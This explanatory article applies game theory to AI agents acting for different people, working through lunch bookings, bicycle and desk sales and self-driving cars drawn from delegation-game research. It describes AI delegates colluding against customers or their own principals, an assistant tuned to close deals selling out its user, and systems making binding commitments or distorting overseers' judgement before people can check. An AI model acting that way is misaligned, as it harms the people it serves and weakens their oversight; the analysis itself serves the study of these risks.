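# Classifying interactions between AI agents that serve different people

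## Principals, delegates and the three kinds of failure

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps, such as searching, sending messages, filling in forms and paying, without a person directing each one. Most agents now available run on large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. As more people use agents, the agents increasingly interact with each other. One person's assistant writes to another's to arrange an appointment, a buyer's agent bargains with a seller's, and two self-driving cars with different passengers share a road.

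In economics, a *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Here, *delegate* means an AI agent that acts for a principal in dealings with other agents.

Suppose Maya and Tom want to have lunch together on Friday and don't mind where. Each leaves the booking to an assistant. Maya's assistant reserves a table at an Italian restaurant, Tom's reserves one at a Thai restaurant, and both of them eat alone. If the assistants were only trying to arrange the lunch, this was a mix-up. But if they come from rival booking services that tuned them to fill tables at their own partner restaurants, the assistants were competing, even though it was still a mix-up between Maya and Tom. People's interests can also conflict while their assistants get along. When Maya sells Tom her old bicycle, their assistants may agree on a price within seconds, even though a lower price benefits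 Tom at Maya's expense.

Whose interests, then, decide what kind of interaction this is: the delegates', the principals', or both?

The answer matters because different failures call for different repairs. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) sort failures among groups of AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. They expect miscoordination, which occurs between agents with the same goal, to mostly shrink as systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because there the agents' goals work against the outcome people want, and a more capable agent pursues its goal more effectively. Someone who classifies the lunch as miscoordination will give the assistants a shared calendar or wait for better assistants, while someone who classifies it as conflict will look at what the booking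 services reward.

### Payoffs, equilibria and how far interests overlap

The vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other parties' choices. A *game* consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Each combination is an *outcome*.

A *payoff* is a number that records how much an outcome is worth to a player. In the lunch example, Maya and Tom each get 1 if both bookings name the same restaurant and 0 if they do not. Only the order of the numbers and the relative size of the gaps between them matter, so multiplying all of Tom's payoffs by ten, or adding three to each, would not change any of his choices. Sourbut (2024) cautions in *Cooperation and Alignment in Delegation Games* that a person's payoffs may roughly track how well things go for that person, but a machine's payoffs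 describe only the preferences implicit in its decisions. A payoff of 6 for a delegate therefore implies nothing about whether it enjoys the outcome.

A *best response* is an action that gives a player the highest payoff given what the others are doing. If Tom's assistant has already booked the Thai restaurant, the best response for Maya's assistant is to book it too. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of actions in which everyone plays a best response to everyone else, so nobody gains by changing their action alone. Both assistants booking the Thai restaurant is one equilibrium, and both booking the Italian is another. Players may also choose each action with some probability, and their payoffs are then averages over the possible outcomes.

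An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good. Sourbut imagines two Stone Age bands that share the food they bring home. If both gather fruit, the outcome is worth 2. If one hunts mammoth while the other gathers, it is worth 1, because one band cannot catch a mammoth alone. If both hunt, it is worth 10. Hunting together is an equilibrium, but so is gathering together, since a band that switches to hunting alone lowers the value from 2 to 1. The two bands can therefore keep gathering fruit even though their interests are fully aligned.

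The bands play a *common interest* game, in which all parties rank the outcomes identically, and so do Maya and Tom at lunch. The opposite extreme is a *constant-sum* game, in which whatever one party gains, the others lose in equal measure, as when two heirs divide a fixed sum of money. Games between these extremes are *mixed motive*, meaning that the parties' rankings are neither identical nor fully opposed. In the bicycle sale, for example, suppose Maya would accept anything over £150 and Tom would pay anything up to £210. A sale at £180 leaves each of them £30 better off than no sale, so both want a deal, but they disagree about the price. Hammond and colleagues think that the vast majority of real strategic interactions are mixed motive.

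The *Pareto frontier* is the set of outcomes in which nobody can be better off without someone else being worse off. For the bicycle, every price from £150 to £210 is on the frontier, because changing the price only shifts money from one person to the other. Walking away without a sale is not on it, because both people would be better off with a sale at £180. Outcomes on the frontier need not be fair. A price of £209 is on it, even though it gives Maya nearly all the gain.

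### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues distinguish their three kinds of failure by asking whether we want a group of agents to cooperate (as in a team) or compete (as in a market), and whether the agents' objectives are exactly the same, different but overlapping, or completely opposed.

*Miscoordination* is a failure to cooperate among parties who share the same goal. Because they rank all outcomes alike, there is a well-defined best result, and they miscoordinate to the extent that they fall short of it. The two bands eating fruit lose 8 of a possible 10 this way.

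Miscoordination requires agents to have the same goal, and symmetric goals are not enough. Two runners who each want to win a race have symmetric goals, but if winning is worth 1 and losing 0, the possible results are worth (1, 0) and (0, 1), which makes the race a constant-sum game. Two members of a relay team, who win or lose together, face (1, 1) and (0, 0), so they do have the same goal. Hammond and colleagues add that people rarely meet this standard in full. Two players on one football team both want to win, for example, but each would also like to score the winning goal. Software can meet the standard easily, especially when a single principal runs several agents on one task. For agents that serve different principals, Hammond and colleagues relax the test to goals that are close enough. They say two self-driving cars on the same road qualify, because the harm of a collision far outweighs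 anything either could gain from a risky overtaking manoeuvre.

When the parties can talk, the problem is often easy, because one can announce what it will do and the others can follow, and nobody has a reason to lie or deviate. It is harder when there is no time to talk, or when the parties already follow different conventions. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this on a small scale with two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model. They trained one copy on the American practice of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and the other on the Indian practice of pulling over to the left, then put both into simulated traffic scenes. Copies without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the specialised pair failed in 31 of 40. The experimenters deliberately created the conflict, and current models are far stronger, so the 77.5% failure rate is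 not an estimate of what happens on real roads. The demonstration does show that two drivers who both want to let an ambulance through can block it when each correctly follows its own convention.

*Conflict* occurs when parties with different goals fail to cooperate and the outcome is off the Pareto frontier. Wars and lawsuits are examples, because they use up resources that the parties could have divided between them. Overfishing also counts, even if no party attacks another. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that they use the word more broadly than most people do, and chose it to distinguish these cases from miscoordination. They cite GovSim, a 2024 benchmark in which groups of language-model agents share a fishing lake, a pasture or the burden of limiting pollution. The best of the 15 models tested prevented the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs.

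The definition depends only on the outcome, which has some odd results. There is no conflict if Maya's assistant bluffs and threatens until Tom pays £209, because that price is on the frontier, but there is conflict if the two assistants politely fail to reach a deal. The definition also explains why Hammond and colleagues leave out constant-sum games when they discuss failures to cooperate. Every outcome of such a game is on the frontier, because nobody can gain unless someone else loses, so cooperation cannot produce a joint gain.

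*Collusion* is unwanted cooperation between AI agents, usually unwanted because it harms a third party or the agents' own principals. The textbook case is firms jointly holding prices above the competitive level at their customers' expense. Economists and lawyers usually think of collusion as secret, and often as illegal. Hammond and colleagues give several reasons why collusion between machines may not fit this description. It may make little sense to ascribe an intent to collude to a simple pricing algorithm, and existing law may not cover what the algorithms do. Lawyers also separate explicit collusion, where the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, where they do not, and this distinction is less clear when machines can pass information in ways quite unlike human speech. Finally, the agents do not have to be rivals, since agents with the same goal can collude if people do not want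 them to pursue it.

Miscoordination and conflict can be identified from the payoffs of the parties involved, but identifying collusion requires a judgement from outside about whom it hurts. Two pricing agents that keep prices high may be on their own Pareto frontier even though they hurt their customers. In a footnote to his hunting story, Sourbut points out that the mammoths were not members of the human coalition, so what looked like cooperation to the hunters would have looked like collusion to the mammoths. His more important point is that cooperation and collusion rest on basically the same abilities, so better tools for one are better tools for the other.

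All of these definitions refer to "agents" and their objectives, although Hammond and colleagues also mention the goals of whoever deployed the agents. When a delegate's goals match its principal's, the classification is the same whichever goals we use. In the lunch example with the rival booking services, it depends on whose goals we use.

### One set of moves, two sets of payoffs

A model that keeps the delegates' payoffs and the principals' payoffs apart makes the difference exact. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, a paper from 2024, provide one. They define a *delegation game* as a triple D = (S, u, û):

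- S is the set of all combinations of actions that the delegates can take.
- u gives each delegate's payoff for every combination in S.
- û, "u-hat", gives each principal's payoff for the same combinations.

S together with u is the *agent game*, which describes the interaction by what each outcome is worth to the delegates. S together with û is the *principal game*, which has the same actions and outcomes but describes what each outcome is worth to the principals. The principals leave every decision to their delegates, whose choices determine what the principals get. So one uses the agent game to predict what will happen and the principal game to judge how well it turned out for the principals.

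Things can go wrong in two ways in such a set-up. A *control failure* occurs when a delegate does not act as its principal would want. A cooperation failure occurs when the delegates work badly together, even if each is acting in line with its own principal's wishes. Sourbut and colleagues trace both to either goals or skill. A car may take the motorway because its objective favours speed while its passenger would rather see the sea, or because it is bad at working out routes. Two cars may cause a traffic jam because they cannot plan together, or because each would have to have the fast road to itself to do well. (The paper goes on to attach a numerical measure to each of these four sources of trouble, and to bound what the principals can lose through them.)

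The model gives each principal exactly one delegate, whereas a company may run hundreds. Principals take no actions of their own, so the model can't represent a person checking a draft agreement before their assistant accepts it. It also leaves out the possibility that principals consider each other's choices when choosing their delegates. Finally, it requires a payoff for every outcome. Sourbut concedes that in practice there may be far too many outcomes to list, that some may be unknown, and that some decision-makers may not behave as if they had payoffs at all. These limitations don't cause problems for small examples.

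### Two cars, two routes

Sourbut and colleagues illustrate the model with two self-driving cars. Each can take route A, the Autobahn, or route B, the beachfront road. The cars' objectives reflect the speed and comfort of the journey. A car gets 6 for the Autobahn and 2 for the beachfront, but if both choose the same road, congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 on the Autobahn or 2 on the beachfront. Each car therefore gets 6 − 3 = 3 when both take A, and 2 − 2 = 0 when both take B. The passengers have their own preferences, which the cars' objectives don't include. In the table, Car 1 carries Passenger 1 and Car 2 carries Passenger 2.

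| Car 1 takes | Car 2 takes | Payoff to Car 1 | Payoff to Car 2 | Payoff to Passenger 1 | Payoff to Passenger 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| A | B | 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| B | A | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| B | B | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The cars choose the routes, so the agent game comes first. If Car 2 takes A, Car 1 gets 3 from A and 2 from B. If Car 2 takes B, Car 1 gets 6 from A and 0 from B. Route A is Car 1's best response either way, which makes it a *dominant* action. The payoffs are symmetric, so A is dominant for Car 2 as well. Both cars therefore take the Autobahn and get 3 each, and (A, A) is the only Nash equilibrium.

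The passengers get 2 and 3, an average of 2.5. For Passenger 1, this is the worst outcome in that column. Both passengers would have received their highest payoffs in the table at (B, A), where Car 1 takes the beachfront and Car 2 is alone on the Autobahn. Passenger 1 would have received 4 and Passenger 2 would have received 6, twice what they get here, for an average of 5.

The passengers would very probably have reached this outcome if they had been driving themselves. For Passenger 1, B is never worse than A (4 against 2 if the other car takes A, 3 against 3 if it takes B). For Passenger 2, A is never worse than B (3 against 3 if the other car takes A, 6 against 0 if it takes B). The principal game has a second equilibrium at (A, B), worth 3 to each passenger, but it is an equilibrium only because each would be indifferent about switching alone.

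Car 1 is mostly to blame. Going down the table, Car 2's payoffs are 3, 2, 6, 0, very close to Passenger 2's 3, 3, 6, 0. Car 1's are 3, 6, 2, 0, far from Passenger 1's 2, 3, 4, 3. If Car 1 had Passenger 1's payoffs and Car 2 kept its own, Car 2 would still take A, Car 1's best response would be B, and both passengers would get their favourite outcome. Neither car lacked skill in the original game, since each played a best response. Car 1 had the wrong goal, which left both passengers worse off.

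The passengers do not have a common interest under the strict definition, because they agree on the best outcome but rank the others differently. Passenger 1 ranks (B, A) first, then (A, B) and (B, B) equally, then (A, A). Passenger 2 ranks (B, A) first, then (A, A) and (A, B) equally, then (B, B). These differences do not matter while (B, A) is available, but if both cars had to take the same route, Passenger 1 would prefer the beachfront (3 against 2) and Passenger 2 the Autobahn (3 against 0). Sourbut and colleagues apply the same strict standard in their measure of how well a group's interests align, which reaches its maximum only when everyone's preferences are identical.

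On a strict reading, the failure in the principal game is conflict, because the passengers have mixed motives and (A, A) lies off their Pareto frontier, though that is an odd word for two people who would have chosen the same outcome. On the looser reading that Hammond and colleagues permit, where goals need only be close, it could pass for miscoordination. In the agent game it is not clear that anything failed. None of the four outcomes in the table gives one car more than (A, A) does without giving the other less, so the cars are on their frontier. That changes if they can randomise. Each would average 3.2 if both independently took A with probability 0.8, and 4 if they tossed a single coin to decide which of them got the Autobahn. Judged against those possibilities, (A, A) is a conflict between the cars too, though it has nothing to do with why the passengers are unhappy.

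Any such encounter can therefore vary in two separate ways. The principals' interests may agree, meaning that they rank the outcomes identically or nearly so, or they may clash. The delegates succeed if they reach the Pareto frontier of their own game, and otherwise fail. Real cases can be borderline on both counts, as the cars are, but the clearer ones fall into four cells, and each cell needs its own examples before it can be labelled.

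| | Delegates succeed | Delegates fail |
|---|---|---|
| Principals agree | | |
| Principals clash | | |

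## What faithful delegation carries over from people to machines

In the empty table, the principals' interests and the delegates' success are separate matters, but they are less separate when the delegates are faithful. If Maya's assistant wants exactly what Maya wants, and Tom's wants exactly what Tom wants, then any clash between Maya and Tom should reappear between the assistants. This is mostly right, though it depends on a fairly demanding sense of "faithful" and leaves open whether the clash ends badly.

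### Four things "faithful" can mean

Suppose Maya advertises her bicycle at £195, and Tom tells his assistant to buy it today for up to £200. When Tom set up the assistant, he told it he would rather wait a week than pay more than £180 for anything second-hand. He also set it to ask him before any payment over £100. Maya's photographs show a crack in the frame, which Tom hasn't noticed.

An assistant that follows instructions pays £195 this afternoon. One that follows Tom's stated preferences waits a week and offers £180. One that serves his real interests reports the crack and advises him not to buy. One that stays within its authority can haggle freely, but needs Tom's approval before it pays. An assistant could meet two of these standards at once, for instance by asking Tom and then paying £195 today, but not all four.

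The four senses affect different parts of a game. Authority limits which actions a delegate can take, so it changes S, the set of combinations of actions. An instruction picks out one or a few actions and doesn't rank the rest. For example, Tom's message gives no guidance if Maya withdraws the bicycle and offers a different one. A payoff function needs a ranking of every outcome, which only preferences or interests provide.

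*Faithful delegation* here means that the delegate ranks outcomes, and lotteries over them, exactly as its principal does. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Someone still has to decide whether the principal's ranking means the one they state or the one that reflects their interests. If it means the stated one, an assistant can be perfectly faithful and still buy Tom a dangerous bicycle because he says he prefers it.

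The definition includes lotteries because negotiators take risks. Suppose the bicycle is sound after all and worth £210 to Tom, and he values a deal at whatever he saves. He can buy it for £180, which saves him £30, or bluff, with an even chance of getting the price down to £155 and an even chance of losing the sale. He would rather buy, because the bluff is worth only £27.50 to him on average. Now suppose an assistant gets 55 for a purchase at £155, 10 for one at £180 and 0 for no sale. It ranks the three results in the same order as Tom does, but it isn't faithful, because it would choose the bluff, which is worth 27.5 to it on average, over the certain purchase, which is worth only 10.

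### The argument that conflict carries over

The argument has three premises:

1. Each delegate ranks lotteries over outcomes as its principal does.
2. The delegates face the same options, and have the same information, as the principals would if they acted for themselves.
3. Whether a game is common interest, mixed motive or constant-sum depends only on the parties' rankings.

If all three hold, the agent game belongs to the same class as the principal game. For example, if Maya and Tom are in a mixed-motive game, their assistants are too.

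Two payoff functions give the same ranking of lotteries exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. So a faithful delegate's payoffs are u = aû + b, with a > 0. Whatever maximises û also maximises u, so both games have the same best responses and Nash equilibria. They also have the same Pareto frontiers, because any change that helps one principal without hurting another does the same for their delegates.

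*Intent alignment* is a looser notion than faithful delegation. It means that an AI system tries to do what its overseers want. The essay *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* uses it in a similar argument about existential risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. It argues that people's intentions conflict, so AI systems that follow them will have conflicting intentions too. The systems will also act too quickly for any existing human process to resolve their disputes, which are therefore likely to spiral out of control. The first step is the carry-over argument. The claim that disputes will probably spiral out of control needs more support, because a clash of interests doesn't have to be harmful. Maya and Tom's interests clash over every pound of the price, yet most sales of second-hand bicycles go through.

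### Testing the premises

Experiments have to establish whether delegates rank lotteries as their principals do, and a principal may even give a delegate different goals on purpose. But small departures from faithfulness affect some classes of game more than others. In the Friday lunch, Maya and Tom have a common interest. If each assistant gets even a hundredth of a point extra for booking its own favourite restaurant, the assistants no longer rank the outcomes identically, and on the strict definition they have mixed motives. In the bicycle sale, by contrast, the assistants still disagree about the price after any small change in their payoffs. So nearly faithful delegates reliably inherit a conflict between their principals, but they may not inherit a perfectly shared interest.

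The premise about classes holds if we adjust the definition of a constant-sum game. If two heirs' payoffs always sum to 100 and we multiply one heir's payoffs by ten, the contest is the same, but the payoffs no longer have a constant sum. We should therefore call a game constant-sum if some choice of units makes the sum constant. Miscoordination and conflict also depend only on rankings, though collusion doesn't.

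The premise about options and information is the weakest of the three. Some differences put a delegate at a disadvantage. Tom could offer to fix Maya's shed as part of the deal, for example, while his assistant can only offer money. But software may also be able to do things that people can't. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022) builds on the political scientist James Fearon's explanations of war. It gives three main reasons why intelligent agents might settle for an outcome when they all prefer another one: private information that somebody has a reason to hide, an inability to make binding promises, and miscoordination.

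Private information can stop a sale between two perfectly faithful assistants. Maya will accept anything over £150. Her assistant believes that Tom's limit is either £210 or £160, with equal probability, and it can make one final offer. Asking for £160 would gain Maya £10 for certain. Asking for £210 would gain her £60 half the time, or £30 on average, so her assistant asks for £210. If Tom's limit is £160, the sale falls through, even though £155 would have suited them both.

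Tom can't solve this by announcing that his limit is £160, because he would say so whether or not it was true. An AI system might be able to prove such a claim. Clifton suggests that agents could make copies of themselves that inspect each other and report back only the information the bargain requires. Two systems could also make a promise binding by jointly building a successor whose goal is to carry out their agreement. With tools like these, Maya's and Tom's assistants would no longer lose the sale, even though they would still want different prices.

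Clifton doesn't expect this to solve everything. Early systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect each other. Becoming transparent takes time that a rival could exploit, and some systems may be too complex to verify. An agent would also need to know that the copy it inspects is genuine. Stronger promises can make matters worse. Suppose Maya's assistant binds itself never to accept less than £200, and Tom's, unaware of this, binds itself never to pay more than £160. Both promises are credible, so Maya and Tom lose a sale worth £60 to them in total. One remedy is to add a fallback to the promise, so that incompatible demands send both sides to another bargaining procedure. Clifton also points out that more credible promises could encourage more threats, and so increase losses overall.

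Agents may have better tools than their principals, such as a shared signal or a binding contract. Sourbut and colleagues observe that one could treat these tools as part of the game, so that the agents and their principals are playing different games, or hold the game fixed and count the tools as skill. They choose the second option, which lets them measure how much interests conflict separately from how well the agents can manage the conflict.

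### Four measures

The scores come in two pairs, each running from 0 to 1. One pair concerns a single delegate and its principal:

- Individual alignment (IA) is how closely the delegate's preferences match the principal's. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are exactly opposite.
- Individual capability (IC) is how well the delegate pursues its own goals, whatever they are. If its choices could get it anything from 0 to 10, given what the others do, and it gets 9, its capability is 0.9.

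The other pair concerns the delegates as a group:

- Collective alignment (CA) is how closely their preferences match each other's. It is 1 only if they are identical.
- Collective capability (CC) is how much of the available joint gain they manage to secure. For delegates that make no individual mistakes, 0 means they can be relied on for no more than the worst equilibrium, and 1 means they reach the highest average payoff on offer.

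The two cars on the Autobahn had a single equilibrium, which gave each car 3, but they could have averaged 4. If they could reliably average 3.5, their collective capability would be 0.5.

Two sets of payoffs can be compared only after their arbitrary units are removed. In their simulations, Sourbut and colleagues do this by subtracting the average payoff from each number, then dividing the results by the square root of the sum of their squares. Individual alignment is then 1 minus half the distance between the delegate's adjusted payoffs and the principal's. Their worked example uses a simpler measure of distance, which gives a score of 1/3 to the car that ignored its passenger's taste for the beachfront and 5/6 to the other car.

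Collective alignment compares each delegate's payoffs with the group's overall payoff, giving more weight to delegates with larger payoffs. For two delegates, the formula reduces to CA = 1 − 2w(1 − w)d, where d is the distance between their adjusted payoffs and w is one delegate's share of the total payoff size.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that the four measures can occur in any combination. For example, a group of highly skilled negotiators may want completely different things, and a perfectly loyal assistant may be incompetent.

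### Multiplying by ten

The weights in collective alignment have a surprising effect. Suppose Maya and Tom now care where they eat. Maya likes Italian best, Tom likes Thai best, and both are fairly happy with Greek. Their assistants are faithful, so each starts with the same payoffs as the person it serves. Each assistant books one of the three restaurants, and if the bookings differ, everyone gets a payoff of 0.

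| Restaurant booked | Maya's assistant | Tom's assistant | Total | Total with Maya's assistant's payoffs × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both Italian | 5 | 1 | 6 | 51 |
| Both Greek | 4 | 4 | 8 | 44 |
| Both Thai | 1 | 5 | 6 | 15 |
| Different | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the payoffs of Maya's assistant by ten doesn't change its ranking of the outcomes, so the assistant is just as faithful as before. The equilibria and the Pareto frontier also stay the same, and the frontier contains all three shared lunches.

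But Italian now gives the highest total instead of Greek. The collective alignment score also rises from about 0.49 to about 0.83, although neither assistant's preferences have changed. The total now consists almost entirely of what Maya's assistant wants, so her assistant agrees with it. Even for two delegates with exactly opposite preferences, the score rises from 0 to about 0.67 when one has payoffs ten times the size of the other's. So a high collective alignment score, unless it is exactly 1, is weak evidence that the delegates want the same things.

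Since a machine's payoffs needn't measure wellbeing, there may be no fact about whether one agent's payoff of 5 is bigger than another's. Sourbut and colleagues answer that any habit of sharing out gains favours some parties over others, and that a weight for each party can describe the habit. The weights might come from the principals' instructions or from market exchange rates, and needn't be fair. On this reading, the factor of ten describes a pair of assistants that settle their disagreements mostly in Maya's favour, not how badly Maya's assistant wants Italian food.

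### Faithful delegates with bad results

Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfect delegates can still produce a terrible outcome (their Lemma 2). Their proof uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other side does.

Suppose Maya is to post the bicycle and Tom is to send the money on the same day, and nobody can enforce the deal. Each assistant can deliver or withhold. Each principal gets 0.99 if both assistants deliver and 0.01 if neither does. If only one delivers, its principal gets 0 and the other principal gets 1. Withholding is better for an assistant's principal whether the other assistant delivers (1 rather than 0.99) or withholds (0.01 rather than 0), so both assistants withhold, which is the only equilibrium.

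Both assistants have an individual alignment of 1 and an individual capability of 1, yet their principals lose 0.98 each out of a possible range of 1. Moving 0.99 and 0.01 closer to 1 and 0 would bring the loss arbitrarily close to 1. There is no control failure to fix, because Maya and Tom would have done the same in their assistants' place. An escrow service that holds the money until the bicycle arrives would solve the problem without changing anyone's goals.

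Even delegates with very similar interests are not safe from this. Suppose two assistants each claim a whole number of pounds from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower claim, but if the claims differ, whoever claimed less gets £2 extra and whoever claimed more loses £2. Two claims of 100 pay £100 each, but claiming 99 against 100 pays £101, so each assistant has a reason to undercut the other. The only equilibrium is for both to claim 2, even though their payoffs never differ by more than £4. Sourbut and colleagues use a game of this kind, the Traveller's Dilemma, to show that collective alignment can approach 1 while the loss approaches the whole range of payoffs.

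Proposition 3 in the same paper covers delegates who are also perfect at working together. If individual and collective capability are both 1, the delegates reach the highest total by their own measure. If individual alignment is 1 as well, the outcome is on the principals' Pareto frontier. If some other outcome were better for Maya and no worse for Tom, their faithful assistants would rank it the same way. It would then have a higher total for the assistants too, and they would have chosen it.

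The principals may still not get the highest total payoff. If the payoffs of Maya's assistant are multiplied by ten, perfectly cooperative assistants book the Italian restaurant. That outcome is on the frontier, but it gives Maya and Tom a total of 6, when the Greek restaurant would have given them 8. The outcome with the highest total for the delegates is certain to have the highest total for the principals only if every delegate's payoffs are in the same proportion to its principal's. Perfect cooperation between faithful delegates therefore prevents conflict in the sense of a wasteful outcome, but it doesn't determine which principal benefits more.

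### How much the principals can lose

Theorem 1 puts these separate problems into a single upper limit on the principals' loss. Let L be the gap between the highest average payoff the principals could have had and the one they get. Then, with the notation slightly simplified,

L ≤ (4K/n) × Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r(w₀ − wₑ) + r(1 − CC)(w₁ − w₀) + R.

The terms on the right are as follows:

- (4K/n) × Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) covers delegates with the wrong goals. There are n principals, m̂ᵢ is the size of principal i's payoffs, and K is a constant that depends on how one measures distance. The term is zero if every delegate is faithful.
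- r(w₀ − wₑ) covers individual mistakes. The delegates' average payoff is w₀ in their worst equilibrium, and wₑ in the worst outcome that their imperfect choices allow. The number r converts the delegates' units into the principals'.
- r(1 − CC)(w₁ − w₀) covers failure to work together, where w₁ is the highest average the delegates could reach.
- R covers unequal weights, like the factor of ten. It can be zero if every delegate's payoffs are in the same proportion to its principal's, or if all the delegates have identical preferences.

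In the failed exchange of bicycle and money, the delegates have the right goals, make no mistakes and use their principals' own units, so only the third term is left. Collective capability is 0 and w₁ − w₀ is 0.99 − 0.01, so the limit is 0.98, exactly what Maya and Tom lose. At the Italian restaurant, the first three terms are zero and only R contributes. Even with the most favourable choice of r, the limit is 1.35 while the actual loss is 1 on average, so the limit is correct but not tight.

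The term for mistakes can be much larger than the mistakes themselves. Sourbut and colleagues construct a game whose only equilibrium gives everyone their best possible result, but where very slightly imperfect delegates can end up with almost the worst result. They add that many games are less sensitive to small mistakes.

The theorem compares the principals' result with the best one available, which may not be very good. If Maya and Tom could both get their favourite lunch, they would average 5, but they can't, and the best they can do is 4. A further result in the paper bounds this gap in terms of the principals' collective alignment. The gap comes from the principals' own preferences, so no delegate can close it without finding a new option.

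To check the theory, Sourbut and colleagues simulated random games with about ten outcomes each. They varied one measure at a time while holding the others at 0.9, and generated 25 games at each step. The principals' average payoff rose with each of the four measures. Alignment mattered more than capability, which Sourbut and colleagues attributed to the ease of coordinating in a small game. Low collective alignment limited the principals' payoff even when the other measures were nearly perfect. The pattern held in further runs with up to about a thousand outcomes, although the limits were looser in larger games and when the other measures were low. The simulations used random payoffs and included no language models or people, so they support the mathematics but don't show how often real delegates fail in any of these ways.

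Sourbut and colleagues also used 100 random games of various sizes to test whether they could estimate the measures from records of what happened. Alignment was far easier to estimate than capability, because one can directly compare what a sample of outcomes was worth to each side. Estimating capability requires knowing what the delegates could have achieved but didn't, and competent delegates may never produce the worse outcomes needed for comparison. Watching delegates only in groups also gives little idea of how each would do alone. To estimate capability at all, the researchers had to assume that no payoff is negative and that they could observe delegates both alone and together, and even then they obtained only upper limits. Their method for alignment still needs the payoffs, which may be hard to list in practice.

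The model gives each principal only one delegate, which leaves out another source of unequal weights. If a company ran fifty agents against Tom's one, a total over all the agents would count the company's interests fifty times, which would have much the same effect as multiplying its payoffs. The model also prevents principals from acting themselves, but some researchers think that AI systems could fight even when their overseers are free to step in.

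### Conflict that overseers would not endorse

In their three-post series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (2022), Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni ask whether intent alignment is enough to prevent conflicts between AI systems. They call a conflict *unendorsed* if it results from a series of decisions that none of the human principals would endorse after suitable reflection. The definition excludes conflicts in which people simply order their AI systems to attack each other, since the problem there is with the people.

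The last of the posts, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022), argues that two things must go wrong for intent-aligned systems to get into a conflict their overseers don't endorse. First, the systems must lack some skill that cooperation requires, or misunderstand what their overseers want in a dispute, such as how bad the overseers would consider a fight. Second, consulting the overseers must fail to prevent the conflict.

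An intent-aligned system may therefore not be faithful in the strict sense, because it can try to do what Tom wants while being wrong about how he ranks the outcomes. Clifton gives the example of a system that learns from human behaviour without correcting for people's biases. If such a system had watched Tom argue with his neighbours, it might conclude that he enjoys arguing, when on reflection he would rather have avoided it.

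The incompatible promises about the bicycle are a small unendorsed conflict. Each assistant was trying to get its principal a good price, but neither Maya nor Tom would have approved a promise that risked the whole sale. The exchange in which both assistants withheld was just as wasteful, but Maya may well endorse her assistant's decision not to send a bicycle to someone who wasn't going to pay, and Tom may endorse his assistant's decision too. They would both regret the outcome but neither decision. So Lemma 2 doesn't by itself prove that unendorsed conflict will occur, and preventing unendorsed conflict wouldn't remove the losses in Lemma 2.

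The obvious objection is that an assistant trying to do what Tom wants should ask him before doing anything irreversible. This seems to work for everyday purchases, since Tom can confirm a price in a few seconds. Clifton and colleagues reply with situations in which asking wouldn't help. A system may already have adopted a design that prevents it from making the promises or disclosures a settlement requires. It may have unintentionally distorted its overseers' judgement, so that they approve something they would once have rejected. Or a catastrophe may have left the overseers unable to intervene. Asking could also fail if disputes develop faster than people can read about them.

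These situations are possible, but the posts don't estimate how likely they are, and Clifton and colleagues say the real disagreements are probably about likelihood and scale. They also admit that "endorsed after reflection" is vague. The argument does show that good intentions in a delegate don't guarantee a peaceful result. How worrying this is depends mostly on whether delegates will make binding commitments before a person has checked them. In the bicycle example, a check would have saved the sale only if it came before the promise.

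A second objection is that intent-aligned assistants could work out how to avoid such conflicts better than we can today. Clifton and colleagues partly agree. They recommend putting off questions that such assistants could answer later and working now on how to use the assistants well, including guidance for overseers on which kinds of commitment to discourage. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that aligning the systems doesn't deal with the risk of failed bargaining between them, and that people can't safely leave the solution to the systems. It suggests that developers are better placed to coordinate in advance, perhaps by building separate systems that are compatible with each other, though success isn't guaranteed. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because an assistant can help people choose a bargaining procedure only if they ask before their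 assistants start to bargain.

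## When delegates cooperate and their principals' interests clash

A good bargaining procedure can stop two assistants from missing a deal, but it doesn't guarantee that the deal serves the people they act for. When principals want different things, the same short, polite exchange of messages between their delegates can end in a settlement, a sell-out or collusion. In a *settlement*, each delegate did its best for its own principal and they met somewhere in between. In a *sell-out*, one delegate gave away value that its principal could have kept. In *collusion*, the delegates cooperated at the expense of people who had a right to expect otherwise, such as customers or the delegates' own principals.

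### A desk for sale

Maya is selling Tom a desk. She would accept £40 or more and he would pay up to £100, so a sale creates a £60 gain for them to share. At £70, each of them gains £30. At £99, Maya gains £59 and Tom gains £1. Both deals are on their Pareto frontier, as is a sale at any other price from £40 to £100, so neither counts as conflict.

Suppose Maya's assistant is faithful, but the company behind Tom's assistant trained it to close deals. Tom's assistant gets 1 for any purchase within Tom's limit and 0 for no purchase. Maya's assistant asks for £99 and Tom's accepts at once.

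In the agent game, the £99 sale looks like an excellent result. Raising the price from £70 to £99 increases the payoff of Maya's assistant from 30 to 59 and leaves the payoff of Tom's assistant at 1. So £70 is off the assistants' frontier, which contains only £100. Someone who classified the sale by the assistants' payoffs would have to call the even split at £70 a conflict, and would find almost nothing wrong with the deal at £99.

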